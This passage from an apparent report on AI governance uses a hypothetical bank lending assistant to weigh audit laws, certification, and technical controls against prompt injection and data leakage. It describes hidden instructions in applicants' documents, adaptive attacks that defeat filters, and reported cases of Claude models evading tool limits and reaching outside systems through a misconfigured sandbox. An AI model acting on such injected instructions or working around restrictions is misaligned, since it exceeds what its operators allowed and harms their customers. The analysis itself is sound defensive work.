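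The same data suggest that an impact assessment should look beyond the model. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised plug-ins, applications or software interfaces (27 percent) and badly configured cloud services (also 27 percent). An assessment that covered only the lending assistant's language model would miss both.

### What New York City's bias audit calculates

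Surveys depend on what companies choose to tell an interviewer, so New York City's attempt to make companies publish audit results offers a different kind of evidence. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless they have had it audited for bias and given the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

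The auditor mainly calculates two numbers for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share who score above the median. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

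Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The calculation also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large group. The law does not require auditors to look at age or disability either.

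Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used real applicants' data and 16 percent used test data. In some of the reports that used test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of any large group above the median whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't detect bias in the tool.

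Real data also had problems. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. In addition, 83 percent of the audits lacked information on the race or sex of some applicants.

Missing data can change the result a lot. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 people applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool instead advanced all 20 women, the rate would be 60/120, or 0.5, and the ratio would be 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

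That is close to a worst case, because it assumes everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the share fell to 28 percent. Even so, a published ratio of 0.85 shouldn't reassure a reader much if it leaves out many applicants.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers published audit reports or notices telling candidates about a tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audit reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with job openings in New York City. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that an employer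 sends only after someone applies.

It would be natural to conclude that about 95 percent of employers broke the law, but the study doesn't show that. Some don't use hiring tools at all. Others use one that the law doesn't cover, because the city's rules apply only if the employer:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

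Whether any of these is true depends on how the employer uses the software, so two companies can use identical software and only one of them needs an audit. The law doesn't cover a company that gives the tool's score the same weight as the interview and the CV, and outsiders can't check how much weight the score gets. Someone who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". A lawyer told Law360 that employers can in effect opt out by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

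Many employers seem to have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. Consumer Reports contacted the employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said it didn't. One company said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The audit law changed how this company uses a system, but the company avoided the audit rather than acting on one, and nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the tool were any fairer.

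Employers that did have an audit could also withhold a bad result. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, yet people at audit firms interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down without explaining why.

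This is unsurprising because an employer with a bad audit may be safer paying the fine than publishing evidence that a plaintiff could use. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues looks worse, since 53 percent of its audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the apparent difference between the two samples comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit can report 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and fourteen combinations). If each ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one. Both samples may also leave out the worst audits.

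Not all employers kept up the yearly audits either. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

### What happened when the state checked the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The city's consumer department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

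Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add an important detail about the 32 companies. The city took them from lists of employers that had already published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only companies that had made some effort to comply, and neither could have caught an employer that needed an audit and posted nothing. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which performs these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

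The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most complaints do not reach the department and job seekers rarely know that a tool has scored them. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to investigate why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

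Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no powers to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it.

This evidence doesn't show whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues think the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers submit audits to a public register and keep old ones online. That would help, but employers could still stay off the register by deciding that the law doesn't cover them. A law could close this gap by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, on what grounds. An inspector could then check the claim by watching recruiters work.

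The bank's risk rating has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the lending department can decide that its assistant only "supports" decisions and so needs no impact assessment, a complete file of assessments won't show how many systems were exempted.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves untested

Outside auditors issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which removes some of this discretion. If an auditor had asked for the lending assistant's impact assessment and found none, its absence would have been useful information.

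But the certificate covers the bank's procedures, not the quality of what they produce. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, point out that the standard and the EU's AI Act both assume someone can turn "accuracy" or "fairness" into something measurable, but offer little guidance on how. One bank might assess accuracy by asking its loan officers whether the drafts seem good. Another might have specialists redo 500 decisions from the customers' files. Both could have a documented procedure, but only the second would know its error rate.

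Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, an AI audit firm, and describe how they get from a named risk to a grade. Their example is the leaking of personal data. The tester puts somebody's email address into the text a model is reading and then tries to make the model reveal it. They used published results for GPT-4-0314, an old OpenAI model:

| What the model saw first | Share of trials in which it revealed the address |
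|---|---|
| No example | 0% |
| One example of a model revealing an address | 51% |
| Three such examples | 84% |

The 45 percent average does not show the most useful finding, that the model refused a simple request but complied under light pressure. The firm therefore grades on the worst result, and it gave the model an E, the lowest grade. A management-system certificate contains no results comparable to those in this table.

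The grade still depends on the auditor's judgment. Eticas gives its highest severity score when a model reveals data from the conversation in at least 60 percent of trials. For data that the model memorized in training, the threshold is 30 percent, because users don't know that this data is at risk. The firm calls these thresholds a first attempt and publishes them only for its worked example, so clients can't check how it would grade most other risks.

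Coverage is also a problem. The firm's taxonomy includes leaking one customer's data to another, one of the four harms the bank worries about, but the worked example had no test for it yet. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge the gap and argue that listing an untested risk is better than leaving it out. The example also used a public benchmark instead of a client's system, so it shows how an audit can measure a risk but not that anyone fixed a product afterwards.

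ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that few companies can have completed a full three-year certification cycle, so evidence about its effect on outcomes will take time. A good study would compare the change in, say, a bank's rate of wrong decisions after certification with the change at similar banks without a certificate. Until such evidence exists, a company choosing a supplier should probably treat the certificate as a reason to expect orderly records, and ask separately for test results on the product it wants to buy.

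### The EU's dates and what regulators ask to see

In the EU, the duty to produce some of that evidence starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as the lending assistant. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it starts on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The postponed duties listed by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment.

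Even after those dates, many systems will be exempt for a while. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties cover a stand-alone system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lending assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore go without the required risk management for years, while an identical one launched in January 2028 would need it from launch. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, including improvements. Vendors will presumably also be the first to judge whether a change is substantial, so they will have some of the discretion that New York's employers have.

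In the United States, insurance supervisors have started to ask about individual systems. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states' insurance regulators coordinate, has developed a set of questions for examiners. Twelve states were due to start trying it out in March 2026. It has four parts, according to Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*:

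- how much the insurer uses AI;
- how it governs AI, which it can answer with a narrative or a checklist;
- details of its high-risk systems;
- details of the data its models use.

The last two parts require more than a policy, because an insurer can't answer them without knowing which systems it has and what data they use. But describing a model doesn't test it, and an insurer can answer the second part with a checklist. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) says the aim is to assess whether insurers' governance practices "may be effective".

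A Pennsylvania commissioner said at a meeting recorded by NAIC (2025) that the association has no authority to make states take part in the trial of these questions. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the association renamed the document the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in August 2026 to avoid confusion about its purpose. The document is neither a certification nor a rating. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, said in *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot* that a vote on the final version was due in November 2026 and that every state's insurance department could use it if it was approved.

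Similarly, New York City's consumer department has agreed to interview employers and, where appropriate, ask them to demonstrate their hiring tools, instead of only reading the audits they post. A demonstration could show an inspector how recruiters use a score, which determines whether the law applies.

Mushahwar and Wagner advise companies to prepare for such requests by keeping five kinds of evidence. For the lending assistant, these would be:

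- a current inventory entry that includes the model's version;
- results of independent tests against limits set in advance;
- records of where the training data came from;
- monitoring logs that show when the assistant's output starts to change;
- a log of each action the assistant takes, tied to a login and a named supervisor.

They suggest that small organizations start with an inventory in a spreadsheet, since this takes time rather than money and the other items depend on it. The logs are the most urgent, because the bank can write a missing policy later but can't reconstruct what the assistant read before drafting a refusal last spring.

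## Technical controls on deployed AI systems

To prevent bad refusals, the bank needs technical controls that act while the assistant is working, since its logs can only help explain a refusal afterwards. The table describes seven such controls as they might apply to the lending assistant.

| Control | What it uses | Rule | How it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The officer's login and the application she has open | Open only that applicant's file | Nobody updates permissions when jobs change | Setting up permissions and handling exceptions |
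| Isolation | A list of permitted connections | Refuse all other connections, and keep nothing from the last customer | Somebody configures it wrongly | Features that need the internet or a memory |
| Separating instructions from data | The source of each piece of text | An applicant's documents can supply values but not commands | The values themselves are false | Some tasks become impossible |
| Input and output filters | Text on its way in or out | Stop anything that looks like an attack or a leak | New wording gets past; harmless text doesn't | Time spent on false alarms |
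| Automatic checks on output | The draft and the figures in the file | Hold the draft if they disagree | One misreading affects both | Time spent on good drafts |
| Human approval | The draft, and the file if the officer opens it | Send, change or reject | The officer approves without reading | Officers' time |
| Reversible actions | The action and the state before it | Delay it, or keep a way to undo it | Nobody notices the error in time | Slower service |

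The bank's choice of model also serves as an eighth control. No control on the list addresses all four of the assistant's possible harms. For example, a permission rule doesn't prevent the assistant from misreading a payslip, and a vendor can handle logs carelessly however accurate the model is.

### Wrong output

One way to reduce wrong output is to choose a model that declines to answer questions it can't answer correctly. Models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often each one guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a factual question correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate of guessing at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026)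 put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't show how many wrong answers a user would see. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other 20. It gives about 12 wrong answers and declines to answer about 8 questions. A second model answers only 50 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the rest, so it gives 2 wrong answers and declines 48. The bank would get fewer errors from the second model, but its officers would have to answer six times as many questions themselves.

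The test also measures recall of facts, whereas the lending assistant mostly reads numbers from a file it is given. A model that rarely guesses about history could still confuse gross and net pay. The ranking is useful for picking a few candidates, which the bank should then test on its own past files.

Whichever model it picks, the bank can add an automatic check. Ordinary software could compare the income in each draft with the salary deposits in the customer's bank statements, and hold the draft if they differ by more than 5 percent. Suppose this check catches 50 of the month's 100 bad drafts and also holds 3 percent of the 9,900 good ones. Officers would have 347 drafts to examine, which would take about 29 hours at five minutes each. They would have caught 60 percent of the 50 errors without the check, so it prevents 20 bad decisions. That is about an hour and a half of officers' time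 per bad decision prevented, compared with nearly 17 hours if officers had to type in every applicant's income.

These figures are invented, and the check could perform much worse than they suggest. If the same model extracts the income from the payslip and the deposits from the statements, it may get both wrong. People who are paid in cash or have three employers would also have their drafts held far more often, so the check could delay customers who already find it hard to borrow.

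### Leaked data

To limit the assistant to the current applicant's file, the permission software must get the logged-in officer's identity and the open application's number from a source other than the model. If the model supplied the number, a model that made a mistake or was hijacked could retrieve any file in the bank.

The assistant should also have no more access than the officer using it. Giving an internal tool one powerful account for all users means engineers have to set permissions only once, but it also lets anyone who gets control of the tool reach everything the tool can reach.

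Isolation prevents other leaks. Each session would run in its own environment, with no memory of the previous customer and no connections except to the file store and the letter system. This keeps one customer's details out of another's letter and stops the assistant from sending data to an outside website. If the vendor runs the model, isolation doesn't keep customer data out of the vendor's logs, because the data has to leave the bank for the assistant to work. In that case, the bank has to rely on a contract or run a model on its own computers.

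*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go according to a security policy. A payslip would be labelled with the applicant's name, and anything the assistant derived from it would inherit the label. The software would block the labelled data from being put into a letter to anybody else.

A document inherits the labels of every file it draws on, so a monthly report that drew on 300 files would carry 300 labels, and under a strict policy nobody could receive it. Developers therefore loosen the rules. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, describes a permissive version that lets an AI agent process untrusted data but blocks particular dangerous destinations. Each exception makes the system more useful but its protection harder to verify.

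An output filter can be a last check on the finished letter. It can be more precise than a filter on staff prompts, because the software has a record of whose letter it is and can block any account number other than the applicant's.

### Hijacking by outside text

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may follow an instruction hidden in an applicant's PDF. The bank can try to detect such instructions, use a model whose developer has trained it to ignore them, or limit what the assistant can do after reading one.

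The best-known design of the limiting kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on what *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) calls the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. For the lending assistant it would work roughly like this:

1. An officer asks for a draft decision on the application she has open.
2. A planning model sees her request and a list of available tools, but nothing that the applicant wrote. It produces a short program: read the payslips and statements, extract the income, debts and missed payments, apply the bank's lending rule, fill in the letter, and save it for the officer.
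3. A reading model goes through the applicant's PDFs. It has no tools and can only return the values that the program asks for, such as a monthly income.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. The policy might forbid sending a letter to an address that appears only in an applicant's document.
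6. If a call breaks the policy, the software refuses it.

The reading model still receives the hidden line and may well follow it. But that model can't open another customer's file or send an email, and the planning model never receives the line. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies such agents, in which a trusted planner fixes the plan before the system reads any untrusted content. A monitor then allows or denies every tool call, including reads.

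This design prevents a hijacked assistant from taking unplanned actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are true. If the bank's program has the reading model decide whether to approve the loan, the applicant's hidden line can supply the answer without violating any security policy. If the program has the model extract only numbers and applies the lending rule itself, the hidden line has to produce a false income. This is equivalent to forging a payslip, a fraud banks have long experience with, and the comparison with salary deposits might catch it.

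The design has other limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that most information-flow systems tolerate leaking at least one bit of information per run, and that designers often relax the guarantee further to keep a system usable. Reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. The plan is also rigid because it is written before anyone reads the customer's letter. If the letter mentions a second job, a flexible assistant would look for the second payslip, but the plan may have no step for that.

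Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much their defence reduced usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and online banking. Their system completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence. Many companies would find that loss, about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended system could do, acceptable in exchange for the security guarantees. But the simulated tasks may need more or less flexibility than a lender's do.

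### Filters and model training

Filters are much easier to install. Some only mark untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, and others are separate models that check whether a document contains an attack. A detector is useful only if it also avoids flagging harmless documents. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test set, NotInject, of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. A bank would see plenty of similar text, such as a customer's letter that says "Please disregard my previous application."

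Developers can also train a model to follow instructions only when they arrive through a trusted channel. According to *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), this approach is strong in principle but requires retraining the model and changing how programs communicate with it. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet can't do either, so it depends on how the vendor trained the model.

The main weakness of both approaches is that researchers often test them against a fixed list of attacks, whereas real attackers can change their methods when something fails. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, notes that adaptive attacks may still bypass defences that seem effective against static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of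 the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Newer models may resist better, but a low attack success rate reported by a vendor is weak evidence of security unless the testers could adapt their attacks.

| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness lost | Can a bank with a rented model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Often near zero in the developers' own tests, often above 90 percent against adaptive attacks | Stops some harmless documents | Yes |
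| Model training | The same pattern | Depends on the model | Only if the vendor has done it |
| Limits on what untrusted text can trigger | Rules out forbidden actions if the policy and software are correct, but not false values | 7 percentage points on AgentDojo | Yes, with a good deal of engineering |

The evidence in the last row differs from that in the other two because the protection comes from how ordinary software handles the model's output. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists persuasion, but it does require someone to have written the right policy.

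### Two hundred attempts

Even a very good filter will probably fail if attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops all of 200 attempts is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one gets through. To bring that down to 10 percent, the filter would have to stop about 99.95 percent of attempts.

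Real attempts aren't independent. If 200 applicants copy the same hidden line from a website, the filter will probably stop all of them or none. But an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 200 tries. The calculation is mainly a warning against judging a filter by its success rate on one attempt.

The damage from an attack that gets past the filter depends on what the assistant can access. If it can access the whole customer database, one such attack could expose every customer's data. If it can open only the current applicant's file, the attacker gets access only to a file he wrote himself. The filter still helps by reducing the number of incidents to clean up, but the bank shouldn't use a good filter as a reason to give the assistant wider access.

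### Uncritical reliance by staff

The experiments with wrong AI advice suggest that human approval is a weak backup for other controls, though many companies rely on it as one. If loan officers did about as well as the very experienced radiologists (45.5 percent) or the people who rejected 39 percent of wrong advice, 55 to 61 of the month's 100 bad drafts would reach customers.

Officers could do better than that because they know the work and can open the customer's file, or they could do worse because bad drafts are so rare. Either way, approval catches only some errors, and the bank should not assume it catches more than the bank has measured.

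The bank can improve approval by asking for less of it. An officer with forty drafts and four hours has six minutes for each. If only 15 of them need her full attention, she has 16 minutes for each of those. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, sort a system's actions into three groups for this purpose:

- For irreversible actions, the system stops and waits for a person to approve.
- For reversible actions with moderate risk, the system acts and a person reviews the action by a deadline.
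- For the rest, people review a random sample, large enough to detect a given problem with a given level of confidence.

Paul and Nandy's framework compares the number of cases waiting with the time reviewers have, which many companies could start doing now. They note that an agent can look up data, score a risk and make a recommendation in under two seconds. A person watching on a screen can't intervene in that time, so human approval works only if the software waits for it.

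It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. A refusal can be irreversible even if the bank sends a second letter the next week, because the customer may have lost the house by then. Leaking a bank statement is clearly irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

Delaying an action is an easy protection when the action can be undone. Suppose the bank drafts 500 decisions a working day and a vendor's update raises the error rate from 1 to 12 percent, so that there are 60 bad drafts a day instead of 5. If the bank holds every letter overnight, it can withdraw the whole day's letters, provided somebody notices the change that evening. Otherwise, customers receive the same bad decisions a day later.

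### When the model works around a restriction

So far the threat has come from outsiders, bad data and tired staff. The model can also be the one that gets around a control. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
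- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

In one case, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

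Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It also withheld many details, partly at the request of the organizations involved, so outsiders can't tell which barrier would have stopped each action. The URL-shortening case still illustrates that a limit on a tool holds only if it covers every route to the same result, and a model working persistently to finish a task may find a route that the engineers overlooked. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

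Network isolation was the missing barrier in some earlier and more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

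A bank could make the same mistake. Its engineers might write in the assistant's instructions that it has no internet access, record this in the impact assessment, and never check whether a connection works. They could easily check by trying to reach an outside address from inside the assistant's environment.

Anthropic has since searched for similar failures in its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reports that it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the walled-off test environment, when the evaluation ran inside the company's sandbox tooling. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. This suggests that isolation mostly fails through bad configuration, at least for now. The finding comes from one company's review of its own work, and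 a search of transcripts can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents did.

Anthropic has also added an automatic check for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When the check flags an action, the software blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action first is sensible because the person can then investigate without having to react immediately.

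None of these incidents involved an office assistant doing routine work, and the models in the hacking tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The incidents don't show how often a lending assistant would try anything similar.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's internal AI tools was part of their route. Binance published its own account, which Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) both summarize:

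- In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its currency, downloaded a tampered program after clicking on a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, another engineer went through a fake job interview and ran the "assignment" on a work computer. It contained malware that evaded the computer's security software.
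- On October 20, the hackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One of these held a token with permission to deploy software.
- On October 29, they used the stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program. Five wallets then sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the hackers in four minutes.

Binance's account of the theft shows fairly clearly that the company lacked a safeguard unrelated to AI, a quick way to revoke the permissions the hackers were using. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorizations during the theft. It eventually froze about $2.85 billion in assets, but the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

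It is less clear what went wrong with the AI tool, because neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne explains how the hackers got from it to the other engineers' computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that those controls were too loose, though a company would probably rebuild anything a thief had used.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the other steps, including "an over-broad deployment permission", as familiar and says none of them needed a model. If he is right about the permission, least privilege would have made the theft harder even after the hackers had taken over three computers. But Segal is an outsider, and Binance's account as reported doesn't describe how broad the permission was.

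Segal also argues that running the interview assignment in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted after use, would have cost nothing and removed "the entire attack". This would very likely have stopped the September step, but it might not have stopped the hackers, who had already got onto one engineer's computer in June by a different method. Isolation also has drawbacks for people who write software all day. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of the work.

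Segal's cheapest suggestion is a non-technical one, that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report running suspicious code during a job interview. Those employees have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means telling their employer about the interview. Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance.

The theft mainly gives the lending bank a reason to treat an internal assistant as part of the attack surface. If the assistant can open any customer's file for any officer, a hacker who takes over one officer's laptop can read every file by asking for it, without breaking into the database. Giving the assistant only the permissions of the officer using it would limit the hacker to the files of that officer's customers.

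### How good the evidence is for each control

The table ranks the controls by how strong the evidence is that they reduce harm. It separates results from benchmarks and experiments from results in real use, because a control can do well in one setting and badly in the other. The ranking is a judgment, and the order of the controls in the middle could easily change.

| Control | Benchmarks and experiments | Real use |
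|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A component of designs such as CaMeL, but not tested there by itself | In IBM's data, about 4 percent of firms with AI access controls had an AI breach, against 32 percent without |
| Isolation | No comparable figures | Four intrusions at Anthropic when a misconfiguration left the internet open; no escapes found from its sandbox tooling |
| Separating instructions from data | 77 percent of tasks completed, against 84 percent without the defence | Little or none |
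| Human approval | Reviewers catch some wrong advice, often less than half | Little or none that counts harm |
| Model choice | Guessing rates from 4 to 59 percent | Little or none |
| Filters | Good against fixed attacks, often poor against adaptive ones | Little or none |
| Reversible actions | No comparable figures | At Binance, transfers continued while staff worked out how to revoke permissions |
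| Automatic checks on output | No comparable figures for a task like lending | Little or none |

Least privilege comes first partly because evidence from conventional security also supports it. Managing administrator rights ranked second in Marsh McLennan's 2023 claims data. Neither that comparison nor IBM's is a good estimate of what a bank would gain, but both support least privilege, and the mechanism is simple. The evidence for isolation is more limited because it comes from a handful of incidents at one company, and incidents can show how a control fails but not how often.

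Separating instructions from data ranks above filters, although there is little evidence of how well either works in real use. A filter that does well on a benchmark can do much worse once attackers adapt. The limits in a design like CaMeL should hold up better because they don't depend on recognizing the attack.

A low place in the table means there is little evidence about a control, not that there is evidence it doesn't work. Automatic checks come last, but they are among the easiest controls for the bank to evaluate. It could run the income check in the background for a month without holding any drafts, have specialists redo a random sample of the decisions from the customers' files, and see how many of the errors the check would have caught.

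## Tests, monitoring and safety cases as evidence for deployment

Running the income check in the background for a month would show how many errors it catches, but the bank would still have to decide how many is enough. The bank should decide before anyone sees the result, because a team that has spent a year on the lending assistant will be tempted to accept any number.

### Turning a requirement into a tested claim

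The bank's policy might include the sentence "The lending assistant must protect customer data." Nobody can test that requirement, because it doesn't define a failure or set how many are acceptable. The bank could make it testable with six decisions, shown here with invented numbers.

| Part | What the bank decides |
|---|---|
| Limit | Another customer's data appears in a draft or letter in at most 1 of 10,000 sessions |
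| Test set | 30,000 automated sessions with invented customers, in the same mix as last year's applications |
| Pass mark | No leaks in those sessions, and none in two weeks of attacks by testers who can change their methods |
| Person who can refuse release | The head of data protection, whom only the chief executive can overrule, in writing |
| Live alarm | Software checks every account number in a letter against the applicant's record, and alerts the security team if a session opens a fake customer file |
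| Rollback rule | After one confirmed leak, the bank switches the assistant off within ten minutes and later restores the last version that passed |

The test is cheap because the customers are invented. Each has a unique account number, so a program can check whether that number appears in anyone else's letter, and nobody has to read 30,000 drafts. If a session costs ten cents to run, the whole set costs $3,000.

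At 10,000 drafts a month, the limit allows about one leak a month. No finite test can demonstrate a leak rate of zero, though some managers will be shocked by the limit and ask for that. With the original sentence, everyone could avoid deciding how much risk the bank accepts. That sentence also omitted the vendor's logs, which need a separate claim with its own evidence.

The alarm needs testing too. Once a month, the security team could make a session open a fake file, then measure how long somebody takes to respond.

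Paul and Nandy propose a formula for a pass mark where the law asks only for "appropriate" performance:

pass mark = the higher of (a) a minimum for the field and (b) the provider's documented baseline minus a tolerated decline

Suppose the provider claims in its documentation that the assistant reads income correctly from 99 percent of payslips, the bank tolerates a decline of half a percentage point, and published results suggest a minimum of 98 percent. The pass mark is then 98.5 percent. The bank records all three numbers and the reasons for them, so an examiner can dispute them. However, a provider can lower its own pass mark, down to the minimum, by claiming a worse baseline.

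Paul and Nandy built 43 automated checks and tried them on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The checks found all 12 problems that manual expert audits had found, none of which appeared in the systems' existing documents. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing failed checks. However, Paul and Nandy counted departures from their own reading of the EU's AI Act as problems, so the result shows that automation can save auditors time but not that it reduces harm.

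### What 300 clean trials support

If a system fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For 300 trials, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent. A system that passes 300 representative trials could still fail up to about 1,000 times in 100,000 uses.

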